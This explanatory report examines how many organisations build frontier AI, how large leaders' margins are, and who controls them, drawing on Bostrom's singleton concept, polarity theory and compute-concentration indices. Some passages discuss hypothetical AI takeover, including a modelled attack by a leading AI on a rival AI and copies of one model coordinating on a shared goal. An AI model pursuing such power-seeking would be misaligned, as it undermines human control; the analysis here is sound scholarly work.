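# Who Holds Frontier AI: Number of Developers, Size of Lead and State or Corporate Control as Variables in AI Scenarios

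## What scenario writers mean by concentration at the frontier

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Very few organisations can build them, and nobody knows whether that will still be true in five years. One company might move far ahead of the others, ten might have similarly capable systems, or a government might take over the work. Governments and think tanks prepare for such possibilities by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of possible futures. One of the things they vary between scenarios is who holds the most capable systems, which is loosely called "concentration at the frontier". The term covers at least four separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

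### Frontier AI and frontier developers

Most definitions of frontier AI are relative. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines it as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier as newer systems improve. Because the standard moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes frontier models as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, so a modest chatbot that can write letters, summarise articles and fix code is general-purpose but not frontier.

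*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) gives two definitions of a frontier model. One compares a model with the most capable ones, and AI companies used it in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The other defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could pose a severe threat to public safety. The paper also records the view that the term is hype, because it draws attention away from harms that people already suffer and towards hypothetical ones. The danger-based definition is less useful for questions about who is ahead. As techniques spread, more organisations will be able to build a model that passes a fixed level of danger, while the group close to the best may grow or shrink.

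Legislators need a definition that lets a company tell whether a law applies to it, so California set a numerical threshold. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. "Large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper, because a developer can then pass 10^26 operations and still be well behind the leaders. To account for this, the law requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting in January 2027, on whether the definitions still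 identify the models and developers at the frontier.

The relative sense of "frontier" is the one that matters for scenarios, so a frontier developer is an organisation that can build frontier AI itself. A firm that sells a popular product built on someone else's model does not qualify, nor does one that downloads and adapts a model. Such firms depend on a supplier for their next improvement, and the supplier can raise the price or stop supplying.

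In December 2026 the main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which is part of the rocket company SpaceX. All five signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists a sixth signatory, Nvidia, which is not included above because it mainly designs chips. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the same six on 6 December, but refers to xAI as "SpaceX". The leading Chinese developers include Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and DeepSeek. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' cost, according to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data and analysis from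 the research group Epoch AI, refers to six leading Chinese AI firms.

### How factors become scenarios

A scenario describes a possible future without predicting it. GO-Science, the British Government Office for Science, leaves the likelihood of its AI scenarios out of scope and intends officials to ask how a policy would fare in each of them. A set of scenarios is useful for this because the scenarios differ in ways that matter. GO-Science's handbook for officials, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), therefore starts from "critical uncertainties", developments that are important for the subject and whose outcome is open. For each one, scenario writers describe two opposite outcomes, extreme but still plausible, and the line between them is an axis. A scenario axis is an uncertain factor whose different values distinguish one scenario from another.

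A scenario writer might use three factors: whether one organisation or several build AI at the largest scale, whether the leader is less than a year ahead of the next organisation or at least a year ahead, and whether companies or governments decide what to build.

The simplest method is the two-by-two matrix. The writer picks two of the factors, say the number of organisations and who decides, and crosses them. The four resulting boxes are one company, one government project, several companies, and several government projects. A workshop then describes life in each box and names it. This method is quick and easy to explain, but it leaves out the size of the leader's margin. The box for several companies now covers both a close race and a world in which one company is two years ahead of the rest, and the writer will settle on one of these, perhaps without noticing.

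Morphological analysis keeps all the factors. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it for problems with many parts that nobody could put into equations. The writer lists every combination of the factors' values and strikes out any whose values could not occur together. Three factors with two values each give eight combinations.

| Organisations at the largest scale | Leader's margin | Who decides | Verdict |
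|---|---|---|---|
| One | Under a year | Companies | Out: a lone developer has no close rival |
| One | Under a year | Governments | Out: a lone developer has no close rival |
| One | A year or more | Companies | Out: a government would step in |
| One | A year or more | Governments | Kept |
| Several | Under a year | Companies | Kept |
| Several | Under a year | Governments | Kept |
| Several | A year or more | Companies | Out: a government would step in |
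| Several | A year or more | Governments | Kept |

Four of the eight combinations survive, and the writer can turn each into a story. Scenario writers usually compare values in pairs on a grid, because one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. This saves no work in a toy example with eight combinations, but it saves a great deal in a real exercise. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, worked with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values. It also checked some triplets, since three values can conflict even when no two of them do. GO-Science cut its first set of AI scenarios from 32 combinations to 13 in this way, and experts then voted for the final five.

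Of the two reasons in the table's last column, only the first, that a lone developer has no close rival, is a matter of logic. The second, that a government would step in once a company is a year ahead, is a guess about politics. A writer who thinks governments are slow would keep those rows and end up with six scenarios instead of four. Published exercises also contain such guesses. CFG dropped the combinations in which the United States and China run an AI arms race before AI can greatly speed up AI research, because governments would probably not treat the matter as urgent until then. That may be right, but it is a prediction, made at a stage that is supposed to remove only incoherent combinations. CFG concedes that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person.

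Definitions can cause a similar problem. GO-Science's handbook says axes should be independent of each other. If the count in the toy example had included only organisations within a year of the leader, "one organisation" and "a year or more" would have meant the same thing, and the two axes would have measured a single factor.

### Why it matters who holds the systems

The most common reason for varying the size of the lead is racing. A developer with a rival close behind loses ground if it spends another month testing a system. RAND, the American research organisation, modelled the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks) and concluded that incentives will keep favouring speed until the competitors can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the dangers. In GO-Science's most extreme scenario,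 the United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. CFG includes a "clear front-runner" among its factors because a developer with a large lead could have more time to work on alignment, that is, on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These are good reasons to vary the lead across scenarios, but weak grounds for believing that a developer with a large lead would use the time to be more careful.

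The second concern is bargaining power, mostly that of countries with no frontier developer of their own. In one of GO-Science's scenarios, AI displaces a large share of British office workers, the profits go largely overseas, and Britain comes to depend more on the United States. In another, where many companies and nations compete at the frontier, Britain depends less on the United States, but Chinese systems become the default in most of the world outside the United States and Europe, and the countries that use them become dependent in a new way. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, from July 2025, uses the degree of centralisation in AGI development as an axis for much the same reason, to examine which states would gain or lose power.

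*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, also sorts scenarios by who has the technology: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. But a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, at a cost that compares well with other ways of getting them, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes fail. If that is right, a scenario that moves straight from "country A is ahead" to "country A dominates" leaves out the hardest step.

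Concentration lowers the risk of misuse by outsiders but raises the risk of misuse by the people who control the AI. When many organisations can build frontier AI, a criminal or a hostile state has more places to get it from, and some of the suppliers will be careless. But the people who run a sole developer have a capability that nobody else can match.

The number and location of frontier developers also affect how well a government can regulate them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The one that goes furthest, the SAFE AI Act, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. That is feasible with a handful of large companies at known American addresses. It would be much harder with fifty, and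 the Commerce Department could not place evaluators in a Chinese company such as DeepSeek. California's legislators raise a related concern in Senate Bill 53, noting that smaller companies behind the frontier may one day build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further laws.

### Four variables, and a fifth thing to keep apart

These arguments depend on different facts, so it helps to give each fact its own name. The argument about racing depends on how close the nearest rival is, and the argument about regulation depends mostly on how many developers there are and where they are located.

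Suppose three companies are at the frontier. The leader is four months ahead, no government directs any of them, and each chief executive needs the board's agreement for major decisions. If a fourth company catches up with the third, the number of developers changes. If the leader instead makes a discovery and is soon fourteen months ahead, the number stays at three but the margin grows. The margin is the distance between the leader and the next developer or country in some stated unit, and it is called a lag when the unit is time. If the government orders the leader to withhold its new model, state direction increases, even though the shareholders still own the company. State direction is a government's power to decide what a developer builds, releases or withholds, whoever owns it. If the leader's chief executive acquires sole command of its strongest model, internal concentration becomes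 as high as it can be, though an outside observer would see no difference. Internal concentration is how few people or AI systems can direct the leading developer's most capable AI without anyone else's consent.

A change in one variable will often cause a change in another. For instance, a company that is fourteen months ahead attracts government attention. But that is a causal claim, and testing it requires keeping the variables separate.

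Availability, meaning how many people can use finished models, at what price and under what restrictions, is separate from all four. Concentration and availability are easy to confuse because GO-Science, among others, puts them on one axis. Its "distribution and model access" scale runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed systems far outperform open ones, and high costs keep the public from using the best models. At 5, many companies and countries compete, open and closed systems are about equally capable, and everyone can afford them.

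Those things can vary independently. A single developer could sell its best model cheaply worldwide, while ten developers could each keep their best model for internal use. Both worlds would presumably fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, although almost every argument about racing, misuse and regulation would have a different conclusion in each. GO-Science itself expects that in 2030 the frontier will still be highly concentrated, but that capable models just behind it will be cheap and widely available.

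Availability still affects the other variables, mainly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CFG treats these models as a separate factor, partly because they make large-scale misuse more likely and partly because they limit any one developer's lead. A rival that can start from a free and nearly equal model has less catching up to do.

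## Unipolar, multipolar and singleton: where the terms come from

Most writers on AI do not separate these variables. They ask whether the future will be "unipolar" or "multipolar". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took these terms from the study of international relations and used them in his work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and their meaning changed in the process. A political scientist would call the world of the 1990s unipolar because the United States was the only superpower, but under the definition most common in AI writing it was multipolar, because no single actor had taken control of the world.

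### Polarity in international relations

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers, meaning states in the top rank for economic and military strength. A system with three or more great powers is multipolar, as Europe was before 1914. A system with two is bipolar, as in the Cold War, and a system with one is unipolar.

A state needs more than a powerful technology to become a pole. Five states had built fission bombs by 1964, according to a table of technology races in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but the Cold War stayed bipolar because Britain, France and China were much weaker overall than the two superpowers. By the same reasoning, a country does not become a great power just by having a frontier developer.

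The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), argued that significant changes occur when the number of great powers falls to two or one. With three or more, a state protects itself partly through its own efforts and partly through allies. It has to judge how strong many other states are and whether each coalition will hold, and each additional state gives it more to misjudge. Most of this difficulty goes away under bipolarity, because each of the two great powers has one main rival to watch and no ally large enough to replace its own efforts.

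A unipolar world has one great power but no world government. Waltz called the absence of any authority above states "anarchy" and held that neither nuclear weapons nor changes in polarity had ended it. The strongest state can often get its way, but the others keep their armies and may refuse to cooperate, and one of them may eventually catch up. Waltz called these shifts in power and weaponry changes *in* the system. A change *of* the system would have to replace politics among self-interested states, as Bostrom's singleton would.

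### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) takes the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

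A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart could each fit this definition. A singleton may leave people to pursue their own aims, as a liberal state does, and a machine might enforce a few background rules so quietly that people would hardly notice it. A singleton could also arise from a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people follow the code and can spot cheats, the rest do better by joining, so it may spread to the whole world without anyone taking charge.

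According to Bostrom, these arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every side would prefer to avoid. A universal moral code is an awkward fit for the phrase "decision-making agency", but Bostrom says that the term is meant broadly. Because of this breadth, calling an arrangement a singleton gives little indication of who benefits. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) pointed out that a singleton is compatible with many people shaping the future together and also with a small group capturing it, so a person could fear capture by a small group and still want a singleton.

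*Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position from which one project could impose a singleton on everyone else. A project has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom treats whether the project would use it as a separate question. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Several actors could have a major strategic advantage at once, so many may be able to cause a catastrophe even if none can take over the world.

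If the transition to superintelligence does not produce a singleton, the outcome is multipolar. *Superintelligence 17*, from researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. *Multipolar Scenarios* (Raemon and Dakara, 2024) gives nearly the same definition on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

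This definition of "multipolar" covers every scenario except a takeover. It includes both a world with two superpowers that have one AI each and a world with a million competing firms, so it loses Waltz's distinction between two powers and many. That distinction matters for scenarios about the United States and China. The definition also counts Waltz's unipolar world as multipolar, because a lone great power has not taken over.

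### Developers, power and AIs

Writers on AI now use "unipolar" and "multipolar" to count different things. Some count developers, and call a scenario unipolar if one company or national project builds all the most capable AI. RAND's axis for the centralisation of AGI development is close to this. Others count the holders of power after the transition, as Bostrom did. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, applies this idea to states, calling the outcome unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future.

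In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They count independently acting AI systems as the poles, so companies and states matter only because they affect how many such systems there are.

These counts can give different answers about the same world.

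| Case | Developers | Holders of power | Independent AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company is ahead, under a working government | Unipolar if nobody else is at the frontier | Multipolar | Depends on the AIs; there may be none |
| Two states have equal AI | Bipolar, with one project each | Bipolar for Waltz, multipolar for Bostrom | Multipolar if each state's AI acts on its own |
| A treaty body controls all frontier training | Unipolar if the body does the training itself | Multipolar unless the body can overrule its strongest members | Depends on what it builds |
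| Many developers run copies of one model | Multipolar | Multipolar, at least at first | Unipolar if the copies act as one |

The company in the first row may be the only one able to build frontier AI, but a working government can tax it, seize it or break it up. Bostrom lists these among the dangers of being the front-runner. That government is one of nearly two hundred. If the company grew strong enough to defy all of them, the answer about power would change, but there would still be only one developer. There may be no independent AIs, if the company's systems only do what its staff tell them. In that case Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's question does not arise, because they ask it only about worlds with at least one power-seeking artificial general intelligence.

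Two states with equal AI do not form a unipolar world under any way of counting, provided they are also roughly equal in other respects and their AIs do not act together across the border. If one state had a far larger economy and army, Waltz might count only one great power despite their equal AI.

The treaty body is harder to classify. It might run the world's only training project, or it might license ten companies, leaving ten developers that one authority can stop. Whether it is also a singleton depends on enforcement. Bostrom would accept a set of global norms as a singleton if they included effective means of enforcement, but a body that its strongest members can ignore does not qualify. Such a body is also difficult to set up, because the states it would restrain have to agree to it first. After the Second World War, a plan for international control of atomic weapons collapsed when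 Stalin recognised that the Western side could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the Security Council, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*.

When many developers run copies of one model, it is unclear how many AIs to count. Bostrom's 2017 paper warns that AIs built from one template might all have the same flaw in the methods meant to control them. A shared flaw would not make them a single agent. Copies that each served their own employer would compete, as two copies of a chess program can. But copies that came to pursue one goal and coordinated their actions would amount to one AI with many owners. This affects Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for preferring a multipolar outcome, which relies partly on the chance that some AIs among many will share humanity's values. If ten companies use the same model, there may be only one such chance instead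 of ten.

Conversely, a sole developer could build several AIs with different goals, and Bostrom thinks it could keep them equally strong more easily than a group of rivals could. But it would have a selfish reason not to build such AIs, since an AI with a different goal would not be working purely for its developer.

### Why the number of developers does not settle the outcome

A world with ten frontier developers can still end in a singleton, because one of them may pull far enough ahead during the transition to disable the rest. Bostrom's key question in *Superintelligence* is therefore how many projects emerge from the transition too closely matched for any one to dominate, regardless of how many entered it.

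Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a similar possibility for two AIs. The leading AI prepares an attack while the other, which started later, prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if it takes less time than the follower's lag and the defence combined. If the lag is 20 days and the defence takes 15, an attack that takes 30 days succeeds and one that takes 40 fails. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two AIs cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining. It illustrates well how two powers could become one, but it is weak evidence that this would happen.

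A singleton can also form without a winner among the original developers. According to a reader's summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how the powers in a multipolar world might unite by treaty, or how a second technological leap might give one of several superintelligent systems the decisive advantage that none gained from the first. Bostrom's 2005 paper adds that a catastrophe could build support for a singleton, and cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars. Neither came close to being a singleton, so they are weak precedents. "Multipolar" describes a world at a particular date, so a scenario that ends with several powers in 2035 does not rule out a singleton in 2045.

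A sole developer may never become a singleton. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years, and it did not take over the world. Whether it could have is disputed. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the commenter JoshuaFox suggested that the Americans could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and had good air defences by 1945. An attack might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. If Lumifer is right, a monopoly on the most powerful weapon of its time was not a decisive strategic advantage. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside the bomb project would have struggled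 to do so.

The other possibility is that the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom thinks that many of the restraints on people, such as their wariness of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, would not apply to an artificial system. That depends on the system's goals. An AI that valued each additional resource as much as the last might accept the bet at slightly better odds, while one whose main goal was to keep what it had would refuse. The human restraints still apply as long as people make the decision.

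A company would also have to avoid being taken over by its own government. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to the transition. If a government succeeded, there would still be a single developer, but it would belong to one state among many.

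## Counting frontier developers

The number of frontier developers depends on who qualifies, on whether the unit is a laboratory, a company or a country, and on how the count allows for differences in size. Reasonable choices give counts from one to more than twenty for 2025 and 2026. Readers therefore learn little from a scenario in which "three developers remain" unless its writer explains how they were counted.

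### Entry rules

The easiest rule to apply is a threshold for training compute, such as the 10^26 operations in California's law. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for its category of models with systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI figures showing that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above the European threshold and two were above the Californian one. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the European threshold (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the Californian one (45 to 148). The number of developers would be smaller, because one developer can release several models a year.

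A threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run to date, so that it rises as runs grow. If a model must use at least a tenth of that run's training compute to qualify, Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models to qualify each year through 2028, with little growth in the annual number. With a cut-off of roughly a third, their median forecast is six to eight models a year, and with a cut-off of a thirtieth it is 20 to 24.

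Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given result, and that developers are shifting compute from training models to running them. The report also warns against rules based on a developer's size, since a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. California's legislators nevertheless added a revenue test for the heavier duties in their law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million after opponents objected. Revenue is a poor measure of who is at the frontier, though it may be a fair test of who can afford to comply. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap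 between their models and the best ones is much smaller than the gap in revenue.

A benchmark rule measures capability more directly. A developer qualifies if its best model is within a stated number of points or months of the top-scoring model. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the cyber capability scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai would count as a frontier developer under a twelve-month limit but not a three-month one. Under a six-month limit, measurement error could determine whether it qualified. Z.ai's lag might be shorter or longer on another benchmark, and no public benchmark covers models that developers keep secret.

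A count could include only developers that are able to train their next frontier model without adapting someone else's. This rule is the most relevant to arguments about racing, because a company that has to wait for another's release cannot overtake that company. It is also the hardest to apply from outside. Neither compute nor benchmark scores show whether a developer has this ability, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that little is known about the in-house frontier efforts of Microsoft and Amazon, which may have a great deal of compute.

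Most counts mix these rules. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI defines frontier developers as those with the most compute, plus those with less compute but globally competitive models, such as the leading Chinese labs. The first release of its data covers only five developers, all American, mainly because its researchers know the American industry better. More than five developers therefore meet Epoch AI's definition.

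### Laboratories, parent companies and rented chips

Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside a company with many other uses for its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Google DeepMind probably used less than a third of that at the end of 2025. Google rents out much of the rest and uses some for products such as recommendation systems. The laboratory's share is the better guide to what it can train this month, but Google's total matters if the company decides to move chips to the laboratory from customers and other products. California's law counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group can be a "large" developer, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

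OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a rule that required a developer to own its chips would exclude both. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, but only Google and Meta are among Epoch AI's five developers. Counting by owner can mislead even when a developer has its own data centres. Until SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, so a count by owner would credit xAI with chips that a competitor uses.

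*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places the four or five biggest technology companies "and those in compute partnerships with them" at the frontier. This leaves open whether OpenAI is a separate developer or an extension of Microsoft. It seems better to count OpenAI and Anthropic separately, because they decide what to build and have their own staff and methods, and to record their dependence on partners alongside the count. Anthropic rents compute from Google, which also competes with it. If Google and Amazon both stopped supplying Anthropic, the number of frontier developers could fall by one even if nothing had gone wrong in Anthropic's research.

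Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they run on their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimates can change by 10 to 25 percent depending on how this compute is counted. Epoch AI includes it for Anthropic, which pays for it, and excludes it for OpenAI, which does not. In a scenario about racing, there is a case for excluding it for both, since the developers may be unable to move those chips to research.

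### Three measures of concentration

A plain count gives xAI and OpenAI the same weight, although OpenAI used nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025. Economists allow for such differences with the Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If there are N developers and each has a share s of the total, the index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

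The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, H, is the probability that two units of compute picked at random are used by the same developer. It equals 1 when one developer has all the compute and 1/N when N developers have equal shares. Competition authorities multiply H by 10,000, and since 2023 American agencies have treated a market above 1,800 on that scale as highly concentrated.

The effective number of developers is the reciprocal:

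Effective number = 1 / H

The effective number of developers is the number of equal-sized developers that would give the same Herfindahl index (H). With four equal developers, H is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one of them takes share from the others, the effective number falls below 4 even though all four remain.

Political scientists have a related measure for great powers. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used it in 1972 to study whether the distribution of military, industrial and demographic strength among the major powers affected how often they went to war. The number of major powers varied between five and eight over their period, 1816 to 1965, and they wanted scores that were comparable across those changes. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, explain the solution, which is to divide the standard deviation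 of the shares by the largest standard deviation possible with N members. This simplifies to:

CON = √[(H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

CON is 0 when all members have equal shares and 1 when one member has everything, however many members there are. International Futures, a long-range forecasting model, uses it as a more systematic alternative to labels such as "bipolar" and "multipolar".

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate all three measures for December 2025. The figures cover the compute each laboratory used for research, training and running its models, measured in H100 equivalents. This unit weights each chip by its 8-bit operations per second relative to an H100.

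| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 0.284 | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 0.258 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 0.163 | 0.026 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
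| Total | 6,127,000 | | 1 | 0.222 |

The Herfindahl index is about 0.222, or 2,220 on the regulators' scale. The effective number is 1 / 0.222, or about 4.5. CON is the square root of (0.222 − 1/5) / (4/5), or about 0.17. By these measures the five developers are fairly close to equal, and the inequality among them lowers the effective number by only about half a developer.

CON is 0 for two equal developers and also for ten, so it is of little use without N. The effective number can hide a dominant leader. One developer with 45 percent of the compute and eleven with 5 percent each have an effective number of 4.3, almost the same as Epoch AI's five, though a scenario writer would describe the two situations very differently. CON is 0.40 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, and the leader's share alone would also distinguish them.

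### How far the estimates can be trusted

The ranges in the table are wide because developers disclose little. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips. A second method, based on what OpenAI spent on cloud computing, gives nearly the same result. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the gap. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips.

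These errors matter more for the ranking than for the effective number. OpenAI's range overlaps with Google DeepMind's, so outsiders cannot be sure which had more. But even if Google DeepMind is at the top of its range and the other four are at the bottom of theirs, the effective number falls only to 3.6. The most equal combination the ranges allow gives 4.9. CON is more sensitive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.32 over the same cases.

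More seriously, compute may be the wrong thing to measure. The figures include chips used to serve customers, which made up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and less than half of Anthropic's. Epoch AI also cautions that the developers with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

### Countries and Chinese developers

All five developers are American, so counting by country reduces them to one, with a Herfindahl index of 1 and an effective number of 1. CON is undefined in this case because its formula divides zero by zero.

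This result depends on leaving China out, and Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for Chinese developers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that six Chinese developers each used 100,000 H100 equivalents in December 2025. The plain count would rise from 5 to 11, the effective number from 4.5 to only 5.4, and CON from 0.17 to 0.32. Calculated by country instead of by developer, the effective number would be 1.2.

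Adding six small developers lowers the frontier's concentration on the Herfindahl index but raises it on CON. Ray and Singer wanted CON to behave this way. They reasoned that if a few great powers keep almost all the strength in a larger system, a smaller proportion of the members holds it, so inequality is greater. They accepted that an economist studying an industry would prefer an index that falls when new firms enter. Scenarios about who can build frontier AI are closer to the economist's case, since each additional developer is another possible rival, supplier or source of an accident. The effective number is also more practical because it changes little when a writer includes or excludes developers with small shares, whereas CON can nearly double because of a disputed rule about which developers to count.

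### Shares of what

The same formulas give very different results when the shares measure something other than compute. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates one index from the number of frontier models each organisation released in 2025 and another from how much customers used each provider's models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses shares of the market for running language models for customers, where OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent in three years. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) weights organisations by how many relationships they have with others in the supply chain.

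| Shares of | Source | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five American laboratories, December 2025 | Epoch AI | 0.222 | 4.5 |
| Market for running language models, early 2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 0.209 | 4.8 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | Akimitsu | 0.049 | about 20 |
| Supply-chain relationships of organisations working on models | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* | 0.036 | about 28 |

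Akimitsu concludes that AI models are among the least concentrated parts of the industry, far less concentrated than advanced chip packaging or gallium refining. That may be right for customers choosing a model, but it does not show that twenty organisations can build frontier AI. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, about three a week, so its criteria for inclusion are much looser than scenarios need. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, with Chinese open-weight models accounting for about 66 percent of usage there in July 2026. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* itself notes that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

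Using the release data also changes the count by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68, which gives an effective number of about 2.4 countries.

Even when shares are measured by compute, the effective number of developers depends on the total used to calculate them. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s are in operation worldwide, and the five laboratories used less than half of that capacity. If the shares were calculated from this total and the remaining chips were spread over many tiny users, the effective number would be about 31. The total should include only the compute of organisations that have passed the entry rule, because owning chips used for tasks such as recommending videos does not make an organisation a competitor in frontier AI.

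### Forecasts of the number of developers

Few forecasters have put a number on future frontier developers. Kumar and Manning come close, because their forecast of model counts needs an assumption about the largest training run's share of all the compute used that year to train released models. If the largest run takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale. For 2025 to 2028 they assume shares centred on about 16 percent, which leaves room for at most six. They expected the number to grow and cited three newcomers, xAI, Inflection and Mistral, of which only xAI is among the five developers with the most compute. The *Compute Forecast* of the AI 2027 scenario forecasts shares of compute instead. It predicts that use will concentrate in the leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in the AI efforts within Google and Meta, with the largest two or three at 15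 to 20 percent each.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, received 362 responses to a survey it ran between 30 April and 16 June 2026 (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how widely they expected the capability to build frontier AI to be distributed in 2035. A score of 0 meant that "two to three actors" would have it, and 100 meant that dozens would have it independently. CFR counted 46 percent as expecting concentration and 54 percent as expecting diffusion. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, with only 10 percent between 40 and 60.

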